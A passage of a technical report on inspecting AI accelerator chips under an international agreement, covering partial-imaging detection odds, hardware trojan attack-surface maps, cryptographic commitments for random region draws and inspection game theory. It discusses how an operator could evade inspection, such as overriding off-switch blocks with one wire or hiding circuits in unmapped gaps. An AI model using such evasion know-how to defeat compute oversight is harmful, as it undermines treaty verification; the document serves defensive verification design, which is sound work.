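Inspectors who can't image a whole die can still calculate how likely a partial search is to find a violation. The probability depends on coverage (the share of the layout they image in enough detail to reveal the violation) and on how many places the violation occupies.

### Coverage and the chance of detection

If small regions, placed at random, cover a share *f* of the die, the chance that they include one particular tiny change is about *f*. If the operator makes the change at *r* independent places, the violation escapes only if the regions miss every one of them, so the formula has the same form as the earlier one for altered devices in a production run:

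chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*r*</sup>

An inspector who images 5 percent of the layout has a 5 percent chance of catching a change made at one site, and about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one change if 60 sites were changed.

| Coverage | 1 site | 10 sites | 60 sites | 300 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 95% | practically certain |
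| 20% | 20% | 89% | practically certain | practically certain |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | practically certain | practically certain |

As a rule of thumb for low coverage, the coverage multiplied by the number of sites must be about three to give a 95 percent chance of imaging at least one site. Imaging 5 percent of one layer of an 814-square-millimetre die takes about two days at 5-nanometre pixels and 10 million pixels a second.

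Sampling therefore suits violations that have to be large or repeated to matter. In the off-switch design with 10,000 licence-checking blocks, an operator who wants to free 1 percent of the computing power has to defeat 100 blocks. At 5 percent coverage, the inspector would catch at least one of them 99.4 percent of the time. If the operator instead adds a single wire that overrides all the blocks from one point, the inspector has only a 5 percent chance of imaging that point.

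A large violation is easier to catch by imaging many small regions than a few big ones. Five percent of the die is about 4,070 squares, each 100 micrometres wide. On average, 14 of them would land on an extra compute unit of 2.8 square millimetres, so the inspector would almost certainly see part of it. One big square with the same total area would have less than a 10% chance of touching the unit.

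Small regions also help if the operator puts the altered sites close together. If sixty altered cells are side by side, one image will probably include all of them or none, so they don't give sixty independent chances of detection. But regions can't be too small, because the edges of each image are hard to align with the declared layout. If the software cannot use the outer 2 micrometres, a square region 100 micrometres wide loses 8 percent of its area, and one 10 micrometres wide loses 64 percent.

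Coverage depends on the number of layers imaged as well as the area imaged on each. If a change is equally likely to be on any of 15 layers, imaging 5 percent of one layer gives only a third of a percent coverage. Extra transistors have to appear in the lowest layer, so an inspector looking for them needs to image only that layer. Cost also varies by layer. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that high-quality imaging of the contact layer costs 16 times as much as imaging a metal layer.

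### Misses inside an imaged region

An inspector can image a change without noticing it. If *q* is the recognition rate, the chance of noticing a change in a region that the laboratory has imaged, then for a single change:

chance of detection = coverage × recognition rate = *f* × *q*

Nuclear inspectors multiply the same two probabilities. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) describes detection as depending on the "selection probability" that inspectors pick a defective item and the "identification probability" that their measurement reveals the defect.

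With a recognition rate of 90 percent, an inspection that images 5 percent of the layout has a 4.5 percent chance of detecting a single change, and one that images the whole layout has a 90 percent chance. If the change is repeated at 60 sites, imperfect recognition lowers the chance of detecting it at 5 percent coverage only from 95 to 94 percent, provided the misses are independent. Misses caused by dust are roughly independent, but those caused by look-alike cells are not. If the software cannot distinguish an XOR gate from an XNOR gate, it will miss the swap at all 60 sites. The inspector should therefore estimate a separate recognition rate for each kind of change, because an average would not show which kinds the software always misses.

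The product also helps the laboratory choose a resolution. Doubling the width of a pixel lets it cover four times the area in the same time, which is worthwhile for a single change unless the recognition rate falls by more than a factor of four. For example, 5 percent coverage at a recognition rate of 90 percent gives a product of 4.5 percent, while 20 percent coverage at a rate of 50 percent gives 10 percent. The coarser images would probably produce more false alarms, though, which also take time to review.

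### Defining the smallest violation that matters

Before choosing how much of the layout to image, the parties have to agree on how large a violation the inspection should catch. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets this threshold as a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. According to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the agency measures a sampling plan by its chance of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to that quantity.

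Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, work through an example with 2,500 used fuel assemblies, each with 96 fuel pins and 2 kilograms of plutonium. To obtain 8 kilograms, a cheat could take every pin from four assemblies or a single pin from each of 384. Inspectors have three instruments:

| Instrument | Time per assembly | Detects | Assemblies to check |
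|---|---|---|---|
| Simple light viewer | 3 seconds | Removal of all pins | 172 |
| Digital light viewer | 1 minute | Removal of 30 percent or more | 543 |
| Gamma-ray scanner | 7 minutes | Removal of one pin | 379 |

The numbers in the last column give a 90 percent chance of detection whichever strategy the cheat chooses, as long as the cheat takes the same number of pins from each targeted assembly. The hardest case for the inspector is when the cheat removes 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, just below what the digital viewer can detect. The scanner alone then has to find at least one of the 14, so it has to check 15 percent of the pond. The whole plan takes about 53 hours of measurement, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic.

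A chip inspector could combine methods in the same way, using an overview image to find extra compute units, a medium-resolution scan to find smaller blocks, and detailed images of selected regions to check single cells. An operator who wanted to cheat would choose violations just too small for the first two methods to detect, so the detailed images must cover enough of the die to catch them. A treaty could set the counterpart of the 8 kilograms at, for example, 1 percent of the chip's computing power. Hidden shutdown circuits have no such minimum, because a single one is enough to disable the chip.

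### Spreading regions over several dies

Dies made from the same masks share one layout, so a laboratory can divide the imaging among them. If it has 20 dies and images a different twentieth of each, it covers the whole layout once. A change in the masks appears on every die, so the laboratory is certain to image it. This supports Scher and Thiergart's proposal to check a small number of chips, provided the concern is a change common to all of them.

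If only one die in ten has the change, the same plan has a 10 percent chance of imaging it, because the laboratory looks at the relevant place on only one die. The table compares four plans, assuming the laboratory recognizes every change it images.

| Plan | One change, on every die | One change, on one die in ten | 60 changes, on one die in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die, all of it | 100% | 10% | 10% |
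| 20 dies, the same twentieth of each | 5% | 4% | 84% |
| 20 dies, a random twentieth of each | 64% | 10% | 87% |
| 20 dies, a different twentieth of each | 100% | 10% | 87% |

All four plans image the same total area. Imaging a different part of each of 20 dies is at least as good as the alternatives in every column, and much better than imaging one die if the altered dies have many changes. Imaging a random twentieth of each die covers some places more than once and misses about 36 percent of the layout.

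For random regions, one formula covers all these factors. If a share *a* of the dies have the violation and the laboratory samples *m* dies, then:

chance of detection = 1 − [1 − *a* × (1 − (1 − *f* × *q*)<sup>*r*</sup>)]<sup>*m*</sup>

The share of altered dies matters most when each has only one small change. If one die in ten has such a change, the laboratory would have to image the whole layout on 29 dies to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. Imaging a single layer of those dies at 10 million pixels a second would take about three years. The 331-beam microscope described earlier could do it in about four days of exposure.

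Using more dies also saves time. With 20 microscopes, imaging 15 layers of the large die at 10 million pixels a second would take four weeks instead of a year and a half. The laboratory has to expose each layer evenly over only a twentieth of each die, but it has to strip 20 dies instead of one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests dividing the work further by stripping each copy of a chip to a different layer, scanning all the layers at once, and using many beams or slices within a layer. At the extreme, with 15 layers and 20 areas per layer, this would need 300 dies. The paper acknowledges that the extra equipment and destroyed chips would make such plans expensive.

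Combining layers from different dies can produce a picture that matches no real chip. If only some dies have an extra connection, the third metal layer might come from an altered die and the fourth from a normal one. The picture would then show a wire that stops where a via should be. An analyst could easily dismiss this as damage from preparation, so the laboratory should check such breaks by imaging both layers on the same die.

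### Dies that may not be identical

All these plans depend on the share of altered dies, which the inspector does not know. If the operator altered 10 dies out of 100,000, a random sample of 20 would include an altered die only 0.2 percent of the time, however thoroughly the laboratory imaged the sample. Harack and colleagues point out that there is no known way to prove two chips identical.

For violations that require many chips, Harack and colleagues cite *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which calculates how many chips an inspector has to check to catch a forbidden AI training run. The chance that a sampled chip took part equals the share of all chips that the run needed. Shavit multiplies this by the chance that the chip saved a copy of the model during the run. If the run needed 1 percent of all chips and 90 percent of those saved a copy, checking 332 chips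 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did.

Altered dies are also likely to come in groups, because a substitute mask affects the wafers that the factory exposes with it. Inspectors may learn little about the rest of the production run from twenty dies on one wafer, so they should take each die from a different wafer if they can.

Cheaper measurements of whole dies can help the inspector choose which ones to open. They only have to pick out dies that are more likely to be different, not prove that the dies are identical. Suppose 100 of 1,000 dies are altered, and a quick comparison flags 100 dies, 50 of them altered. A flagged die would then have a 50 percent chance of being altered, compared with 10 percent for a die chosen at random. The inspector should still open some unflagged dies, because the comparison may miss the alteration that matters.

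Measurements of power use and timing can reveal only fairly large additions. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* reports that such methods typically find malicious circuits no more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the original design. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, the smallest detectable addition would have 8 million to 80 million transistors, while the hidden shutdown circuit described earlier needs about 300.

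Huang suggests combining infrared photographs with self-tests. The chip would calculate a checksum from data it stores during both normal operation and testing. An altered chip would need extra storage and gates to fake the correct checksum. Huang estimates that on a 28-nanometre chip, a checksum with only a few bits of stored data would force the operator to change several square micrometres, which would visibly alter how infrared light scatters. Newer processes have smaller features, so the checksum would need more data. The operator might also spread the extra gates over a wide area, and Huang notes that inspectors may need to measure signal delays to rule this out. The estimate is a rough calculation rather than an experimental result, but inspectors could use the method on the chips that will go into service, not just on samples.

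### Giving more attention to risky places

Some changes are possible or useful only in certain places, so some parts of the layout are more suspicious than others. Uniform coverage does not account for this. The 10,000 off-switch blocks, each 20 micrometres wide, would take up about half a percent of the large die. A laboratory could image one layer of every block in about four and a half hours. This would completely cover changes inside the blocks on that layer, but deciding which other areas to image is harder.

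*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) introduces a tool that could help, IC Attack Surface (ICAS). Chip designers can use it to estimate how many opportunities a finished layout gives a dishonest factory to add a circuit. The factory has to find room for the new gates, reach a sensitive wire and connect the two, and ICAS has a measure for each task.

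- **Trigger Space** counts the gaps and their sizes. Rows of standard cells consist of small slots called placement sites, and the tool groups adjoining free sites together. It treats filler cells as free space because a factory can remove them without affecting the circuit.
- **Net Blockage** is the percentage of a sensitive wire's surroundings that other components block. The four sides on the wire's own layer count for two-thirds of the score, and the layers above and below count for one-third.
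- **Route Distance** is the shortest distance, along horizontal and vertical lines, from a gap to an unblocked part of a sensitive wire. The tool compares it with the normal length of wires on the chip, because a signal on a very long wire may arrive too late.

The designer first labels the most sensitive signals, such as the one that gives a program full control of a processor. The tool then traces backwards through the netlist to find wires that influence them. Trippel and colleagues traced back two levels of logic in their tests.

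One study tested 60 layouts of a small processor against known malicious circuits, which ranged from two cells in 20 placement sites to 187 cells in 2,553. Packing cells more tightly reduced the number of large gaps, but some remained even when the target was to fill 90 percent of the area. The study also tested a defence that fills the space near sensitive wires with cells whose removal a test would reveal. This reduced but did not eliminate opportunities for attack on the processor and two other circuits. The more effective defences in the study still left tens to thousands of ways to add a circuit.

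### Using the map in an inspection

An inspector could run this kind of analysis on the declared layout and use the results to decide which areas to image. The sensitive signals would be those the treaty depends on, such as a licence-checking block's output, the inputs of a debugging port and the wires from the fuses. The inspector should choose these signals independently of the operator, who could leave one out.

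Trippel and colleagues say that cells typically occupy only 60 to 70 percent of the placement sites, so checking all the free space would still mean imaging about a third of the area. Route Distance and Net Blockage can narrow the search to the gaps from which a new circuit could reach a sensitive wire. The laboratory could image those gaps on the lowest layer and the exposed parts of the wires on the metal layers. Added cells are relatively easy to recognise.

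The map is incomplete, however, because ICAS covers only added circuits. Trippel and colleagues knew of no substituted circuit that was both hard to detect and easy for an attacker to control. Dorschel and colleagues later made a backdoor by swapping look-alike cells, which needs no free space. They note that one person with access to the design files could make such a swap, and normal production would then copy it onto the chips. The inspector should therefore also mark cells that have look-alikes and can influence a sensitive wire.

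Trippel and colleagues also assume that the designer is honest and that the factory has little time. They consider it very hard for a factory to make room by moving existing cells, partly because this would delay production, which usually takes about three months. A state that controls both the designer and the factory could plan the space in advance. *TroLLoc* (2024) argues that designers should test defences by trying to insert circuits, not only by estimating vulnerability. *Rethinking IC Layout Vulnerability* (Wei, Zhang and Luo, 2024) uses simulation to assess the threat. The planted changes that measure the miss rate could also test the map, if an independent team chose the sites and the inspectors checked how many fell in the places marked as risky.

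An agreement could reduce the area that must be imaged by requiring layouts with fewer gaps. *Security Closure of IC Layouts Against Hardware Trojans* (2022) reports a method that removed an average of 90.3 percent of open placement sites but increased power use by 18.5 percent. If gaps took up 35 percent of a die, the same reduction would cut them to about 3.4 percent, and a laboratory could image the remaining gaps on one layer in a little over a day.

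*A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (Eslami, Johara and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra power use by moving neighbouring cells into any gap of 20 or more adjoining sites. The paper tests this method on twelve public circuits. The method breaks up large gaps, but smaller ones may remain, and an operator could spread a circuit across them. In Trippel and colleagues' ranking, placing an added circuit therefore goes from "trivial" to "difficult", but does not become "not possible".

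Even a good map should not determine all the regions. For example, an inspector might think there is an 80 percent chance that a single change would be in the riskiest tenth of the layout. If the budget allows 5 percent coverage, there are several ways to divide it:

| Where the inspector looks | Chance if the estimate is right | Chance if the change is outside the risky tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the die | 5% | 5% |
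| Only in the risky tenth | 40% | 0% |
| Four-fifths in the risky tenth, the rest elsewhere | 32% | 1.1% |

The operator may be able to work out the same map and avoid the places it marks, so the last plan gives up some of the map's benefit to ensure that no part of the die is completely safe for the operator.

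## Choosing regions the operator cannot anticipate

A map of risky places is much less useful if the operator can predict how inspectors will use it. The masks fix the layout before production starts, so if inspectors choose regions only after taking custody of the dies, the operator can no longer change what those regions contain.

### What an operator can still predict

A late choice does not help if the inspectors have fixed habits. They may always start with the compute units, or avoid the edges of blocks because images there are hard to align. An operator who has been through a few inspections will notice which places nobody looks at. People are also bad at choosing at random because they tend to spread their choices too evenly.

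The operator may also know which dies it will have to hand over. It can then make sure that those dies are clean, and the choice of regions no longer matters. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered that someone might tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample. One of Dresher's examples was items from an assembly line under an agreement limiting military production.

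### The draw, step by step

A procedure that deals with both problems could run as follows.

1. Before the factory makes the masks, the operator files a commitment to the declared layout. This is a short code that fixes the contents of the file without revealing them.
2. When a batch is finished, the operator lists every die in it by wafer and position.
3. A joint random draw picks the dies. Inspectors collect them at once, and both sides seal the containers. They take more dies than they plan to open, so that a second laboratory can check a disputed finding.
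4. Each side chooses a secret random number and gives the other a commitment to it.
5. Both sides reveal their numbers. A program that they agreed on in advance turns the combined number into a list of regions and layers.
6. The operator discloses the declared layout for those regions, and the inspectors check it against the commitment from step 1.
7. The laboratory images the regions. Either side can rerun the program later and confirm that the images come from the right places.

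The operator commits to the declared layout before the regions are drawn, so it can't revise the layout to match an altered die once it knows the regions. The final check that the photographed regions match the draw protects the operator, because inspectors can't photograph a valuable block and claim that it was chosen at random. Each batch needs a new draw, since the operator learns from each inspection which regions the laboratory examined.

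*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring data centres, uses the same order. The data centre's owner first files commitments to records of what its chips did, and the other party then demands a random subset of those records.

### Commitments and coin-flipping

Commitments are usually made with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, often 256 bits. Moving one polygon in the layout would change the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code. If the file is only a small number, the other side could hash every possible value and look for a match. To prevent this, the sender attaches a long random string to the number before hashing.

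A tree of hashes lets the operator prove that one part of the layout matches what was filed without disclosing the rest, which a single hash of the whole layout would not allow. The operator cuts the layout into tiles, hashes each one together with a random string, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left, and files that hash. An 814-square-millimetre die with 15 layers has about 1.2 million tiles of 100 by 100 micrometres, which takes 21 rounds of pairing. To prove that a tile belongs to the filed layout, the operator discloses the tile, its random string and 21 other hashes. The string and hashes together take up less than a kilobyte.

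Joint random draws go back to Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981), in which Alice and Bob, a divorced couple living in different cities, want to flip a coin for the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice tells him it came up tails, he can't check. In Blum's solution, Alice commits to a number, Bob guesses a property of it, and Alice then reveals it.

Blum used arithmetic where a modern system would use a hash function. Suppose Bob multiplies two primes, 7 and 11, and sends Alice the product, 77. Alice picks 10, squares it, divides by 77 and sends Bob the remainder, 23. She would have gotten the same remainder from 32. A quick calculation puts 10 and 32 in opposite classes, so Bob can only guess which class Alice's number belongs to. She then reveals 10, and the coin is heads if he guessed right. To cheat, she would have to find 32. The difference between 32 and 10 is 22, which shares the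 factor 11 with 77, so anyone who can find both numbers can also factor Bob's product. Blum suggested primes of 80 digits, which made factoring impractical in 1981, though computers have since factored products of that size.

For a chip inspection, the two sides can add their secret numbers. Suppose the die has 81,400 squares, numbered from 0, and the operator has chosen 52,318 and the inspectors 60,907. The sum is 113,225, and subtracting 81,400 gives square 31,825. If either side chose its number at random, every square was equally likely, so each side only has to trust its own random choice. Without commitments, whichever side announced its number second could choose it to select any square it wanted. Real secret numbers would be much longer, so that the program could use their sum to pick thousands of squares.

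Either side might quit when it sees the result. Blum anticipated that a player who disliked the outcome might claim the other's message never arrived, and proposed signed messages and a judge who can enforce completion, but governments have no such judge. If a refusal only led to a new draw, an operator who could refuse once would cut a 5 percent chance of detection to 0.25 percent. The operator should therefore reveal its number first, before it can know the result, and the agreement should count a refusal as a failed inspection.

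### Public randomness services

The parties could also use a random number that neither of them produces. NIST, the US standards agency, and the University of Colorado Boulder run a free service called CURBy, which publishes random numbers every day. Its equipment measures pairs of entangled photons, whose properties are more closely correlated than classical physics allows. Researchers can use the strength of the correlation to certify that nobody could have known the results beforehand. In its first 40 days, the system produced a number in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. NIST mentions audit selection as one possible use.

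*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) points out that even if the source is unpredictable, someone could tamper with the steps that turn measurements into a published number. CURBy therefore records each step in interlinked hash chains that several organisations maintain, so that outsiders can check the whole process.

A rival government might still not trust a number from a US laboratory. NIST says that other services can join the network, so no single party controls it. The two treaty parties could also exchange commitments to secret numbers of their own, wait for a broadcast they had named in advance, and then reveal their numbers and add them to the published one. The total is unpredictable if at least one of the three numbers is. The broadcast would also reassure other treaty members that the inspectors and the operator had not arranged the result together.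 The agreement should name a backup broadcast, because attempts to produce a number occasionally fail.

### A game with two zones

A random draw can still favour some regions over others, and the theory of inspection games helps to work out how strongly. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines such a game as a model of an inspector who checks whether another party keeps a legal obligation it may have an interest in breaking.

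Suppose a die has two zones. A successful violation is worth 4 to the operator in zone A and 1 in zone B, and the inspectors can image only one zone. Assume for now that they find any violation they image and that there is no penalty.

| Inspectors' plan | Expected gain in zone A | Expected gain in zone B | Operator's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always image A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Image each with probability 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
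| Image A with probability 0.8, B with 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The third plan is the best because it makes the two zones equally unattractive to the operator. Imaging either zone more often would raise the operator's gain in the other. The even split does worst, since it spends half the effort on a zone that matters little. Always imaging zone A is better, but it leaves the operator a certain gain of 1 in zone B.

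Penalties strengthen the case against leaving any zone out. If a violation is worth *v* and being caught costs *F*, the operator expects to gain nothing when:

chance of detection = *v* ÷ (*v* + *F*)

With a penalty of 2, the required chances are two-thirds for zone A and one-third for zone B. These add up to 1, so the inspectors can just meet both. With a heavier penalty, the operator would expect to lose by committing a violation in either zone. But no penalty, however heavy, deters a violation in a zone that the inspectors never image, so every zone where a violation has some value needs a chance of imaging above zero. Without penalties, inspectors on a small budget may do best to skip zones where a violation would be worth very little, but they then cannot deter one there.

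Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem across whole countries. Baker describes how an early system for verifying non-proliferation focused on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably.

### Games about chip testing

Researchers have applied the same reasoning to malicious circuits. Saad, Sanjab and colleagues (2017), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Game*, consider a manufacturer that inserts one of four types of circuit, which do damage of 1, 2, 4 and 12. The buyer can afford to test for two types, and a manufacturer that is caught pays a fine of 8. Solving their equations gives the following chances of testing for each type:

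| Damage | Chance that the buyer tests for it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 12 | 71% |

The buyer tests for the mildest type half as often as for the worst, although the mildest does only a twelfth of the damage. The manufacturer loses about 2.2 on average whichever type it picks. It would do better to stay honest, but the model does not include that option. Saad and colleagues chose the damage figures for illustration and assume that a test for the right type always works, so the percentages are not a guide for a real inspection.

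They also ran a version in which both sides misjudge probabilities as people do in experiments, overrating small chances and underrating large ones. The manufacturer then chose the milder types more often, which is another reason to keep checking for them.

*The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) credits Kamhoua and colleagues with the first study of this kind and lists several extensions, including human error and testing budgets. In another extension, the defender first learns the attacker's habits, which the attacker can exploit by deliberately playing badly. Inspectors should therefore be cautious about reducing coverage of an area just because earlier inspections found nothing there.

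### Several production runs

If an agreement covers many production runs and inspectors can open dies from only some of them, the operator may also try to predict which runs the inspectors will choose. Dresher's model deals with this case, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution.

Suppose there are three runs and one inspection, and the operator gains 1 for an undetected violation and loses 1 for a detected one. By von Stengel's formula, the inspectors should check the first run with a probability of one-quarter. If they skip it, they should check the second with a probability of one-third, and if they skip that too, they should check the third. The operator can still expect to gain 0.5, largely because it knows when the inspectors have used their only inspection and can then safely violate in any remaining run.

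Drawing separately for each run, with a one-third chance of inspection each time, would remove this advantage. The average number of inspections would stay at one, and the operator's expected gain would fall to about 0.33. But the workload would be uneven, because inspectors would have to do two or three inspections about 26 percent of the time.

### Areas that hold trade secrets

An operator may ask inspectors to stay away from parts of the die that contain trade secrets, such as a new multiplier design. In the two-zone game, again without penalties, excluding zone B raises the operator's expected gain from 0.8 to 1, while excluding zone A raises it to 4. The increase depends on what a violation in the excluded area could achieve. The size of the area is a poor guide to that, because a hidden shutdown circuit would fit into almost any area an operator might ask to exclude.

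The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets states protect secrets during inspections. Its *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* covers inspections that one state requests because it suspects another of a violation. Under a system called managed access, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether certain listed substances are present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has protected is unrelated to the suspected violation, and it may not use the protections to conceal a violation. It can propose a different site boundary, but the new boundary must include the whole area that the other state asked to inspect.

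A chip agreement could start by requiring the operator to list the areas it wants to exclude when it files the commitment to its layout. If the operator could add to the list after the draw, it could veto any region the draw picked.

The agreement could also cap the total excluded area. A cap of 0.3 percent of an H100-sized die, or about 2.4 square millimetres, would leave too little room to hide a complete extra compute unit, which takes up 2.8 square millimetres. The cap would do little against small circuits, so the parties could also ban exclusions around the signals that the treaty depends on, such as the output of a licence-checking block.

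A separate random draw could also cover the excluded areas. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists "random selective access" among its protective measures, under which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of the buildings to inspect. If an operator listed 20 sensitive blocks and the draw selected two, each block would have a 10 percent chance of being inspected. By the formula above, this would discourage a violation only if the penalty was more than nine times the gain. In exceptional cases, the Convention also allows a site to admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive part, and a laboratory could likewise show images of these blocks only to individual inspectors.

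Inspectors can still examine the border of a block that stays closed, much as they log and photograph vehicles leaving the site during a challenge inspection. On a chip, they could image a narrow strip around the excluded block on every layer and compare the wires that cross it with the declared layout. For a block one millimetre square, imaging a strip 5 micrometres wide would take about 80 seconds per layer, or 20 minutes for 15 layers, at 5-nanometre pixels and 10 million pixels a second. This would reveal an undeclared wire into or out of the block, but not a hidden function that used only the declared wires.

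A more ambitious approach is to compare images of the secret area with the layout inside a closed system that reports only whether they match. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes such a system for data-centre records. The system has no network connection, several independent computers repeat the work and check one another's results, and only a result in an agreed format leaves the room. For chips, the microscope would also have to be inside, because it produces the images that the operator wants to protect. The operator would then have less reason to request exclusions, but inspectors would still not know whether the secret part of the design was harmless.

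### Publishing the method or keeping it secret

Inspectors could publish the whole inspection plan in advance, including the regions to be imaged. Operators could then see that everyone gets the same treatment, and laboratories could prepare. This works if the inspection covers the whole layout, as when a laboratory images a different part of it on each of several dies. With partial coverage, the operator would know which places are safe from inspection.

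The opposite policy is to keep the whole method secret. Secrecy makes it harder for an operator to design around the inspection and hides weaknesses, such as the kinds of change the software tends to miss. But methods leak, and operators learn from each visit. Other governments could not tell whether the inspectors had chosen regions fairly or had searched for a competitor's secrets. An operator who underestimates the chance of detection may also attempt a violation that knowing the true chance would have deterred.

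Publishing the rule and drawing the regions at random avoids most of these problems. Von Stengel describes an inspector who announces the inspection probabilities and lets "a 'roulette wheel' or other randomization device" decide each case. Building on Michael Maschler's work from the 1960s, von Stengel shows that announcing the probabilities can be better for the inspector than using the same ones unannounced. The operator sometimes commits a violation in the unannounced game, but complies in the announced one as long as inspections remain, because the inspector could always make compliance the better choice by raising the probability very slightly.

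*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) concludes that this kind of leadership applies naturally to inspections. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the idea to inspections that can produce false alarms, as any comparison of chip images will.

Publishing the probabilities doesn't help the operator if the inspectors have set them well. An operator who knows the 80–20 split between zones A and B still can't expect to gain more than 0.8. If the inspectors have misjudged the zones, however, publication helps the operator find the mistake. Suppose a violation in zone B is really worth 3. The operator could then expect to gain 2.4 there, which is more than the 2 it could get under an even split. Inspectors who are unsure of their estimates should therefore give every region a higher minimum chance of being chosen.

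The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has for years used a published rule with a random draw. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires it to choose certain chemical plants for inspection by weighted random selection. The version that took effect in 2012, described in OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), scores each plant by features such as its products and output. It sorts the plants that inspectors have not yet visited into three pools of roughly equal size. The most relevant pool gets 85 percent of first inspections, the middle one 10 percent and the least relevant 5 percent. With 127 inspections a year, 5 percent of them reserved for repeat visits, the pools get about 103, 12 and 6 first inspections. This split targets the most relevant plants but maintains deterrence, because even the least relevant ones could be inspected. The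 rules also limit each plant to two inspections a year, which creates the counting problem described above.

According to slides from the OPCW, an earlier version of the rule first picked a country, with equal chances for all, and then a plant within that country. A plant in a country with few others was therefore much more likely to be picked. Inspectors would make a similar mistake if they first drew a block on the die and then a spot inside it, because a security block 20 micrometres wide would get as many images as a compute unit with 7,000 times its area.

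A random draw also spares governments from having to accuse anyone. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on data from 33 arms control treaties and note that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They recommend automatic triggers for AI inspections. A scheduled draw for every batch of chips would work similarly, since no government would have to request it.

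Some details, such as the software's miss rate for each kind of change, can stay secret without weakening the published rule, because nobody needs them to check that a draw was fair. The inspectors should not depend on that secrecy, though, because a state with its own chips and microscopes could measure similar rates itself.
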